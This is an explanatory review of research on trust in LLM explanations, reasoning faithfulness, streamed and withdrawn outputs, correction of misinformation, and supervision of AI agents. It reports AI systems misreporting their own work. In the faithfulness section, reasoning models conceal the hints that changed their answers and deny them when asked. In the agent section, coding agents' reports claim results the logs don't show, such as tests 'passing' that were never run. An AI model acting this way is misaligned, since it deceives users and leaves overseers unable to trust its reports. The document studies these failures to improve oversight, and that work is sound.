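In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether visible reasoning helps people reject wrong answers. They used hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian university entrance exam, and recruited high school graduates who knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person saw eight problems with finished answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement.

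The study had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the text that the model generated before answering. The third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, generated by another model to support the answer as correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

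Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

Someone who accepts three right answers and two wrong ones has a false trust of 40 percent. Someone who decides by flipping a coin will average about 50 percent, because half of the answers are wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
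|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the table, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged (it rose from about 53 to 55 percent, calculated from the reported precision and recall). People who saw the full trace judged 60.4 percent of all answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided explanations, compared with 53.8 percent for people who saw only the answer. For traces, these results don't support the researchers' conclusion that both traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people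 tell right answers from wrong ones.

The study's introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, but in the table, false trust is highest with the answer alone. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the traces gave them some useful information.

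The conclusion fits one-sided explanations a little better, since acceptance rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, though by only 4 points for wrong answers. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two of them has a standard error of around 7 points. By that rough standard, the only clear changes from the answer-only group are the increases in acceptance of right answers with full traces and with one-sided explanations. The 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations could be chance.

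False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people accept 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones, as they did with full traces, but the AI is right 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept 675 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so false trust would be only 7.4 percent, even though they would be no better at spotting a mistake. The separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are therefore more informative than the false trust figure alone.

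### When an explanation convinces

Two later analyses in the same study give a more complicated picture. The first divides the judgements by how well people knew the problem. Among people who thought they might solve it with more time, 64.0 percent of judgements were correct with two-sided explanations, 61.7 percent with full traces and 47.4 percent with the answer alone. Among people who said they could not solve it, full traces did slightly better, with 58.9 percent correct, compared with 56.7 percent for two-sided explanations and 46.7 percent for the answer alone. This second ranking is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident. The groups are small, so neither ranking is reliable.

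The second analysis separates cases in which people found the explanation helpful from cases in which they didn't. Here the worry about persuasion has better support. People who found a full trace helpful accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, although nearly half were wrong. Combining this with the reported accuracy and false trust gives separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers:

| Full trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
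|---|---|---|
| People found it helpful | about 89% | about 84% |
| People did not find it helpful | about 53% | about 22% |

People who found the trace helpful hardly distinguished between right and wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit of showing traces came from the ones people found unhelpful, which seem to have made them suspicious for good reason. However, people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and deciding that an answer was wrong may have made them less inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

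These figures help explain how a reasoning trace can be useful on average and still mislead people. A muddled trace gives them a reason to doubt the answer, but a fluent trace that ends in a wrong answer does not, and they accept that wrong answer about five times out of six.

Two-sided explanations, which give reasons for and against an answer, are meant to raise some doubt even when the argument is fluent. In one published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, but the reasons against its answer included a possible sign error and a possible misuse of a symmetry rule, neither of which had occurred. The reasons against an answer may therefore be a list of possible errors, without evidence that any occurred. A reader who knows enough maths can use the list to check the solution, while for others it may work as a general warning.

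People who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. A general warning should reduce acceptance of both right and wrong answers, so two-sided explanations would be better than a warning if a larger study confirmed this result. The evidence so far is only suggestive, and full reasoning traces did about as well overall.

### Flaws that readers miss

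How well visible reasoning protects people depends on whether they notice its mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one image each, with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its finished reasoning. They created flawed versions of sound reasoning by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was in neither the image nor the description. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

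| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, but only 39.4 percent of missing steps. That figure overstates how many people spotted the gap, since 15.5 percent reported an error when the reasoning was sound. The question may also have encouraged people to look harder than they normally would. But some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case it was reasonable to pass over them.

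Trust averaged 1.99 when people reported an error in flawed reasoning and 3.12 when they didn't, which is close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who miss an error keep relying on the AI as though the error did not exist. But people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to report errors, so noticing the error may not explain the whole gap.

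Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. With phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5 percent reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for cautious wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated certainty increased both trust and acceptance, but they manipulated it differently. Park and colleagues changed adverbs and verbs throughout the reasoning, and each person saw only one version. Sun's participants saw a sentence stating how certain the AI was, and they saw certain and doubtful versions one after another, which would have made the contrast obvious. The studies also asked different kinds of questions, and people can form their own view of a moral case more easily than they can recall a fact. Both results are reasons to be wary of confident wording, but only Sun's is evidence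 that it makes people accept more answers.

A visible contradiction can keep people from relying on a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions. Participants treated contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable. In the second study, 308 people answered difficult questions using replies the researchers had prepared. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

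Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. People relied on those wrong answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. But the researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed in other ways, for example by having wrong answers that were easier to doubt.

The overall effect of explanations in this experiment matches what Palod and colleagues found for one-sided explanations, but not what they found for full traces. The style of the explanations may matter. Kim and colleagues used the supporting details that chatbots normally give with an answer, whereas a raw trace includes hesitations, repeated checks and wrong turns, which give readers more chances to notice that something is wrong.

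In all of these studies, people could read the whole explanation before deciding. Someone who acts while the reasoning is still streaming is less able to check it. They may miss a contradiction because the second of the two conflicting statements hasn't appeared yet. They also can't tell whether a missing step is still to come or the model has skipped it, and people were already poor at noticing missing steps in finished reasoning.

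### Why a trace may not show how the answer was reached

People often treat visible reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the factors that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, so even a correct proof can be unfaithful if other factors produced the answer.

The clearest tests add something to the question that is likely to influence the model, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument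 for the answer that didn't mention the hint that had changed it.

*Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by William Walden, extends this work. It reports that models denied relying on hints even when asked about them directly. The experiment can't establish the intention to deceive that the title implies, but the result suggests that asking a chatbot why it gave an answer won't reliably reveal what influenced it.

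Models can also produce unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separately asked models questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must have been wrong, and the pattern suggests that a general tendency to say yes affected the answers.

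In tests by Boppana and colleagues, a model's internal activity revealed its answer to easy questions before it finished writing out its reasoning. The steps it wrote after that point can't have first led it to the answer, although they may confirm it or occasionally change it.

Reasoning text may not need to make sense to improve a model's answers. Palod and colleagues cite experiments by Karthik Valmeekam and others in which specially trained models reached correct solutions after generating intermediate text with no meaningful connection to the problem. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the text before it was a sound argument, though the experiments don't show that the reasoning in commercial chatbots is meaningless.

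People's sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. In Palod's study, participants said that 83.0 percent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent of the full traces. But the one-sided explanations came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3, which was given the finished answer and told to justify it, so they contained no record of how the first model had reached that answer.

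How much it matters whether visible reasoning is faithful depends on what someone uses it for. A student checking a proof can test each step, whether or not the steps describe the model's internal processing. Unfaithful reasoning can also help a reader make simple predictions, such as what the final answer to a maths problem will be, because provisional answers in such problems rarely change.

Unfaithful reasoning is a bigger problem when the reader wants to know why the model recommends one option. Suppose the office worker choosing between two suppliers mentions in the request that a colleague likes the first one. The visible reasoning compares prices and delivery times, then recommends the first supplier. If the model chose that supplier because of the colleague's opinion but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the worker may take the recommendation as independent support for the colleague's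 view. Reading the reasoning to the end wouldn't reveal the problem, but asking again in a new chat without mentioning the colleague might.

Summarizing a reasoning trace makes its faithfulness harder to judge, because the summary can leave out a relevant step. Palod and colleagues had another model reduce each trace to fewer than 250 words. People who saw these summaries accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full traces (66.0 percent compared with 75.0 percent), and slightly fewer wrong ones. With groups of 25, these differences could be due to chance.

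### Decisions while the text is still arriving

The experiment by Tan and colleagues came closest to measuring early reliance on streamed text, because people worked with a live chatbot and the software recorded when they copied something. About 90 percent copied text at least once, and 46 percent pasted some. The researchers report only totals, so it isn't clear how much copying happened before a reply was complete.

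The team has published an anonymised dataset that might answer the question. Another researcher could try to use it to compare the time of each copy with the estimated end of the reply. The software released 25 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply took 12 seconds to appear. After a 9-second wait, it would have been complete 21 seconds after the request, so someone who copied a paragraph at 15 seconds was copying from a partial output.

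That would still give an incomplete picture. Some people copy a paragraph to keep it while they read the rest, which does no harm if they check it later. The software also prevented people from sending a new request, editing the old one or asking for another reply until the current reply finished. Anyone who could tell from the first line that the chatbot had misunderstood had to wait, so the records can't show one of the most sensible reasons for acting early.

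The other experiments in this section are even less direct. Zhou's participants watched text appear but answered questions only once it was complete. Sun's participants completed a questionnaire after each trial, where they decided whether to accept the answer. Participants in the studies by Palod, Park and Kim judged finished output.

A stop button like the one Procopio and colleagues used for charts would give a more direct measure. One group could accept a streamed recommendation at any point while reading it, and another would have to wait for the end of the same text. In some cases, the last paragraph would reverse the advice in the first. Comparing how often each group made the wrong choice, and how much time the first group saved, would show whether acting early left people worse off.

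## What remains after an output is revised or withdrawn

Live captioning software often rewrites words that viewers have already read. A chatbot usually leaves its words on the screen but may contradict them later in the reply, and some products delete a reply after displaying part of it. In each case, people can go on using the earlier version even after the system corrects or deletes it.

### Why captions and translations change

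A speech recogniser displays its best guess immediately and revises it as more of the sentence arrives. *Modeling and Improving Text Stability in Live Captions* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives examples recorded from commercial products in August 2022. Apple's translation app went from "OK thank you so" to "Ok so I'm" and then to "OK so it is 11" before reaching a final version about an event. Google Meet sometimes changed only a comma or a capital letter. Even a small change can push words onto another line, so viewers have to find their place again.

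Translation software has the further problem of word order. German often puts the main verb at the end of a sentence, so an English translation of the first half has to manage without it. Many systems translate the whole unfinished sentence again each time a new word arrives and replace the previous version. Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2020), in *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation*, follow one German sentence through this process:

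| Latest German word (and its meaning) | Words deleted | English on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Neue (new) | – | New |
| 2: Arzneimittel (medicines) | 0 | New Medicines |
| 3: könnten (could) | 0 | New Medicines |
| 4: Lungen- (lung) | 1 | New drugs may be lung |
| 5: und (and) | 3 | New drugs could be lung and |
| 6: Eierstockkrebs (ovarian cancer) | 4 | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer |
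| 7: verlangsamen (slow) | 5 | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer |

Until the last word arrives, the screen tells viewers that new drugs may *be* cancer.

The usual measure of this instability is normalized erasure, the number of words deleted along the way divided by the number of words in the final text:

$$NE = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=2}^{I}\big(|o_{i-1}| - |LCP(o_i, o_{i-1})|\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$th version on the screen, $I$ is the number of versions, $J$ is the length of the last version, and $LCP$ is the longest opening that two successive versions share. Normalized erasure is always zero for append-only text. In the example, the software deletes 13 words before producing a final text of 8 words, so the normalized erasure is 13/8, or 1.625.

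The measure treats everything after the first changed word as deleted, even if the same words reappear in the same places. At the last step, only "be" changes, but the measure counts five deletions. Over the whole example, only 4 of the 13 deleted words are replaced by a different word in the same position. *Faster Re-translation Using Non-Autoregressive Model For Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020) therefore proposes an alternative that penalizes changes more when they look bigger on the screen. Neither measure accounts for meaning. A change from "fifty chairs" to "fifteen chairs" matters far more to someone ordering chairs than a change from "may" to "could".

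Arivazhagan and colleagues score only the quality of the final text. They also treat a word as useless until it stops changing, so the fourth English word counts as arriving with the seventh German word, even though viewers have seen some word in that position since the fourth German word. That is a sensible way to time a translation, but viewers don't know which words are final.

### Hiding the last few words

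Most changes happen near the end of the text, where the translation depends on words the speaker hasn't said yet. One remedy is to hide the last few words until the sentence is complete. In the German example, hiding the last two words would reduce the deletions from 13 to 6, but the first English word would appear with the fourth German word instead of the first. Hiding the last five would eliminate deletions, but viewers would see nothing until the fifth German word, and most of the sentence would appear at once at the end.

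Another remedy is to make the software favour the wording it has already displayed. In *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*, Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019) tested both remedies on English-to-German translation of TED talks. They measured accuracy with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the final text matches a human translation.

| Method | Delay until words settle | Deleted words per final word | Accuracy |
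|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 4.13 seconds | 2.11 | 20.40 |
| Favour earlier wording | 3.00 seconds | 0.72 | 20.03 |
| Hide the last 10 words | 5.98 seconds | 0.53 | 20.40 |
| Favour earlier wording and hide the last 5 | 4.11 seconds | 0.12 | 20.17 |

Hiding words doesn't affect accuracy, because the full sentence appears in the end, but it adds almost two seconds of delay. Favouring earlier wording makes words settle sooner but slightly lowers accuracy, because the software sometimes keeps a choice it made with less information. Together, the two methods cut deletions by 94 percent with almost no change in accuracy or in the delay before words settle, but viewers no longer see an early, unreliable version of the last five words.

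Systems that never revise don't seem to have an advantage. In the 2020 comparison, a system that deleted fewer than one word for every five in the final text matched or beat specialised append-only systems at the same delay. *Improving Stability in Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) describes a method that prevents the most extreme rewrites by capping how many words the software may revise.

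### Do viewers prefer stable captions?

In the study by Liu and colleagues, 123 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched 30-second video clips with recordings of live captions. The captions came in four versions: raw output from Google's speech recogniser, output shown only when the recogniser's confidence was above 0.85, text stabilised by the researchers' own software, and stabilised text with smooth scrolling and fading. Participants then rated six statements about things such as comfort, distraction and eye fatigue.

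All three alternatives did significantly better than the raw captions. The smoothly animated version also did better than the confidence-threshold version on five of the six ratings, all except how easily people could follow the video. More flicker was associated with worse ratings, but the correlations were modest, about 0.3.

Participants in this study saw real partial output, in captions that changed on the screen. But the study didn't measure what they understood, and making captions more stable can make them less accurate. The researchers' software leaves a displayed word unchanged if the new one means nearly the same, so "disney land" stays when the recogniser changes it to "Disneyland". It also skips a word that belongs in the middle of the text if adding it would disturb an existing line. If the skipped word were "not", viewers might like how steady the caption was but understand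 the opposite of what the speaker said.

Newer caption research has focused on other problems. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) compares American television captions, which typically arrive 7 to 12 seconds late, with automatic captions that arrive about 2 seconds late. The viewers are deaf or hard of hearing, so captions matter far more to them than to most crowdworkers. The study varies the captions' source and delay, not how often displayed words change. There seems to be no newer user study of flicker itself, and none that shows whether viewers act on a word the software later replaces.

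### When a reply says yes and later no

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a train ticket is refundable. The reply opens with "Yes", goes through the conditions, and ends by saying that this type of ticket isn't refundable after all. A reader who stops after the first sentence keeps the wrong answer, even though an evaluation based on the reply's conclusion would mark it as correct.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 100 yes-or-no questions. In 80 replies the answer is right throughout, in 12 the first sentence is wrong but a later one corrects it, and in 8 the answer is wrong throughout. The evaluation gives the chatbot a score of 92 percent. Readers who leave after the first sentence get the right answer only 80 percent of the time, and if three in ten readers do that, the average reader gets it 88.4 percent of the time. (These numbers are made up. In replies that begin with the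 right answer and then abandon it, leaving early would help.)

Evaluators could use the translation researchers' method of timing words to record how far into a reply the answer stops changing. Two chatbots with the same final score could differ a lot on this measure, and the difference would matter most to people in a hurry.

Most evidence about how people react when a chatbot corrects itself comes from corrections in a later message. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot named Drew for about 15 minutes. Drew falsely claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't sleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, one group received a correction from Drew, another from an expert chatbot named Dr. Kerry, and another from a web page.

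| Who made the correction | Drop in belief (7-point scale) | Trustworthiness of Drew (1–7) | Expertise of Drew (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief could be due to chance, but people trusted the chatbot Drew significantly more if it had corrected itself. Several took the correction as a sign of honesty. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't show that, because people rated Drew only at the end and Drew made a mistake in every group. Self-correction may still have damaged trust, but less than the alternatives did.

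The experiment also differs from a reply that reverses itself after three sentences. Drew made its correction through a guided discussion, repeating the claim, asking for the person's reasoning, challenging it with evidence and inviting them to reflect. Everyone stayed to the end, so nobody could miss the correction. A reply that shifts from yes to no without marking the change is more like the contradictory explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues, which made people less willing to rely on the answer.

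### Replies that disappear

Some chatbots remove text that a safety filter has flagged. In January 2025, *The Guardian* reported that users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had seen replies on sensitive political subjects, such as free speech in China, appear and then vanish. A message replaced them, suggesting that users talk about maths, coding and logic instead.

An application may have to withdraw text that it displays before a content filter has finished checking it. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service has described two options for developers. By default, the service holds text in a buffer until the filter has passed it. In asynchronous mode, text appears immediately, and a warning follows within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. The developer must then decide what to do about the text already on the screen.

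A slower stream may expose people to more of what the filter later removes. A thousand characters of English is roughly 250 tokens, which the system generates in about four seconds at 60 tokens a second. A person reading six tokens a second gets through about 25 tokens in that time, so they may not have reached the offending passage when it disappears. If the application slows the display to reading speed, they could have read nearly all of it.

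Developers also have to decide how much text the filter should check at a time. Waiting for the whole reply provides the most context but loses the benefit of streaming. A filter that checks every token has the least context to work with. If someone asks how to stop a frozen program, it could block a reply that begins "First, kill the parent" before the word "process" appears. *FreoStream* (2026) says that because such filters lack the later text, they block harmless replies on sensitive subjects and become less reliable against users who deliberately try to get around them.

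*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system checks each sentence as soon as it is complete and displays it only if it passes. At 60 tokens a second, readers would wait 0.4 seconds for a 24-token sentence, plus the time the check takes. If the system checked a whole 600-token reply before displaying any of it, they would wait at least ten seconds. But a sentence that looks harmless can turn out to be part of a harmful set of instructions after it has been displayed.

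Other filters run alongside the stream and stop it partway. The one in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) classifies each token as it arrives and ends the reply when the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. Lowering the limit reduces the amount of harmful text readers see but stops more harmless replies. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead estimates how harmful the likely continuations would be, so it can stop the reply earlier, although everything readers have seen by then may be harmless.

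These papers test how well filters detect harmful text, but they do not study what readers do when a reply stops or disappears. Readers also can learn very little from a deletion. The filters check for harm, not accuracy, so the deleted text may have been accurate. If a half-finished answer about mixing two cleaning products disappears, one reader might conclude that the mixture is dangerous, while another might assume a technical fault and act on what they remember.

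### The continued influence effect

Even people who remember a correction may keep reasoning from the original claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Unlike anchoring, it always starts from a claim that people first read as fact.

The classic experiment is by Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes how American students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, which may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later read that the closet had been empty. A control group learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but those who had read the false report were more likely to use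 the flammable materials to explain the fire. The effect was very large, at 1.52 standard deviations.

Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online in French with 44 people. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to questions such as where the explosions had probably occurred, and the results again showed a lasting influence of the false report. (The paper gives 0.397 standard deviations as the smallest effect that the sample could reliably detect. The usual calculation puts it at nearly 0.9, so the study is good evidence of a large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.)

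The comparison with people who never saw the false claim is essential because some people will suspect flammable liquids in a warehouse fire whatever they have read. In a 2019 version by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers, the control group's message mentioned the paint and gas cylinders only to say that they weren't there. Both groups then referred to them equally often. Either the correction had worked completely or mentioning the materials was enough to bring them to mind, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

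Across many studies, misinformation has much less influence after correction, on average, than it did in the original study. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. A correlation of zero would mean that corrections eliminated the influence, and the difference from zero was barely statistically significant. Some topics may not produce the effect at all. *Did he or didn't he?* tested in three experiments whether a retracted accusation continued to affect people's impressions of a person. One experiment found a small effect and two found none.

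Researchers also disagree about which studies should be combined in a meta-analysis. Chan and Albarracin (2025), replying to critics who argue that corrections of science misinformation are effective, explain that their meta-analysis had combined several different kinds of correction experiment. The fairest reading is that corrections usually remove most of a false claim's influence, but people can keep relying on a story that explains an event well even after it has been corrected.

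### What makes a correction work

A correction works better if it replaces the false explanation instead of just removing it. In a later experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that giving people an alternative cause reduced the influence of the original one. Readers who are told only that the closet was empty still need to explain the explosions, and the flammable materials are the only explanation they have. If they also learn that lightning struck the building, they can explain the explosions without the materials.

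Repeating the mistake when correcting it also seems to help. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 74 students read pairs of short news reports. In one story, the first report said that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. The second either didn't correct this, attributed the fire to lightning, or reminded readers of the arson report before ruling it out and blaming lightning. The students' reliance on the original cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with the new cause alone, and 0.49 when the reminder was added. They recalled that the explanation had changed in 53 percent of cases with a reminder and 32 percent without one. There was no group that never read about arson, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.49 was due to the false report.

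On this evidence, a chatbot that writes "I said earlier that the ticket was refundable, but it isn't, because it's an advance fare" should do better than one that just ends with "not refundable". Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim, which favours a chatbot that corrects itself. Corrections work less well if that source seemed credible, if it had repeated the claim, or if time had passed before the correction.

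According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), explaining the continued influence effect to people in detail beforehand also made them rely less on outdated information, but didn't fully stop them from relying on it.

### Corrections that arrive within seconds

Johnson and Seifert tested whether a correction works better if it arrives before the reader has had time to build on the mistake. They gave some people the correction immediately and others later in the story, and both groups drew equally many conclusions from the false information. This appears to conflict with the meta-analysis, which found that delays make corrections less effective, but some of the studies it covers may have had much longer gaps than a few pages of reading.

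In that experiment, even the "immediate" correction came after people had read a complete message at their own pace. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the correction came roughly half a minute after the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested the continued influence effect with captions that change after a second, or with a streamed reply that reverses itself three sentences later. The effect could be weaker in these cases, because a viewer who sees "fifty chairs" for one second may hardly have taken it in. It could also be stronger, because nothing marks a change in a caption as a correction, and readers can't weigh a correction they don't notice.

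The research applies least well to deleted replies. The students in these experiments learned that a claim was false, and some also learned what was true. Someone whose chatbot reply disappears learns neither, and has no particular reason to stop believing the part they read.

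## Supervising an AI agent while it is still working

Stopping an agent may not undo what it has already done, just as a reader may still remember a chatbot's reply after the application withdraws it. A person supervising an agent therefore can't assume that waiting is safe. If the agent is deleting the wrong files, it will have deleted more of them by the time it writes its final report.

### What the supervisor sees

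Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, shows its user most of the usual kinds of partial output. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the display. Before the run, the user sees a plan and can edit it. During the run, the system describes each action, summarises groups of actions, shows the browser live and saves screenshots. It asks for approval before doing anything irreversible.

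Commercial agents vary in how much they show. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 newcomers use Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Manus lists its steps and keeps a detailed log beside a live view of its computer, while Operator has a plainer chat window with a small preview. Users can take control of either agent partway through a task. One of the main problems for participants was that the agents overwhelmed them with too much communication.

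Even a long log leaves out the choices an agent makes without comment. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin's tasks, Magentic-UI had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Someone who didn't know that residents pay a different price could find every step in the log sensible.

Coding agents' final reports leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A typical session had 59 actions, and the final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A short report can't avoid such omissions, but some reports also claimed results that the log didn't support. One stated that all tests had passed, although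 the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

These were reports at the end of a session, so they don't show how accurate progress messages are. But the same model writes both, and a supervisor who reads "tests passing" halfway through has the same reason to check the log for the test run.

### When to stop a run

The earlier rule for acting or waiting assumed that nothing happens while a person waits. With an agent, the supervisor has to compare the harm from letting it continue with the cost of interrupting it. Let $p$ be the chance that the run is going wrong, $H$ the harm averted by stopping now, and $R$ the cost of a needless stop. The supervisor should stop the run when

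$$pH > (1-p)R$$

Suppose an agent is reorganising a shared folder, and the supervisor notices strange new file names. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it has misunderstood her. If it has, letting it finish will add 200 minutes of repair work. If it hasn't, stopping it will waste 10 minutes. On average, stopping saves 0.1 × 200 = 20 minutes and wastes 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes, so she should stop it.

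The break-even chance is $R/(H+R)$, which here is 10/210, or 4.8 percent. If she stopped 100 runs in this situation, 90 of the stops would be needless and waste 900 minutes in total, but the other ten would save 2,000 minutes. A supervisor who follows the rule may therefore look overcautious to anyone who counts only how many of her stops were needed.

$H$ includes only the harm that stopping can still prevent. If the agent has already renamed nearly all the files, stopping it might save only 20 minutes of repairs. The expected saving is then 2 minutes, so she should let it finish. Stopping can also cause damage. If an agent is converting customer records to a new format, an interruption may leave half of them unreadable by either version of the company's software. That damage reduces $H$ if the run was going wrong and increases $R$ if it wasn't.

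Stopping an agent is most valuable just before an action that can't be undone. Such actions seem to be rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 0.3 percent of the actions in their sessions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. At most, about a fifth of the sessions included one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through the company's public API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A supervisor who can't watch everything would do well to watch for irreversible actions.

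### Odd steps and good starts

A supervisor can stop a good run because of one odd step, or let a bad run continue because it started well. To avoid both errors, she needs to know how well an early step predicts the rest of the run.

Suppose 4 percent of runs go wrong, and an odd step appears early in 30 percent of the bad runs and 10 percent of the good ones. The chance that a run is going wrong rises to 11.1 percent after an odd step and falls to 3.1 percent after a clean start. Given the figures in the folder example, she should stop the run with the odd step and let the other continue. But a clean start removes less than a quarter of the risk, so she has little reason to stop watching.

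Someone supervising an agent has no reason to act on odd steps if they are just as common in good runs as in bad ones. This may be true of departures from the agent's own plan. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to later change or remove the agent's code when a session had strayed further from the plan.

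However, the comparison sorted steps into only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would have counted as following its plan. A supervisor can reasonably ignore a change in the order of the steps, but this result is no reason to ignore an edit to the wrong file.

People seem to relax after an AI system starts well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking a system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it was doing a good job. The researchers then asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, failed a visible check on others, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on the rest. People readily identified the code that visibly failed. They often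 missed the hidden defects while feeling confident, because their checks were too general or they misread evidence of the defect.

The experiment tested how people check code an agent has produced, not when they stop a run, but it suggests that supervisors wait for an obvious failure before they look closely. If an agent does the wrong thing without an obvious failure, they may not notice until the harm is done.

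### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's study includes data on real runs of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

Interruptions also increased with experience. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. News reports of the study could disagree about whether experienced users intervene much more, because the difference is only four percentage points but the higher rate is nearly double the lower one.

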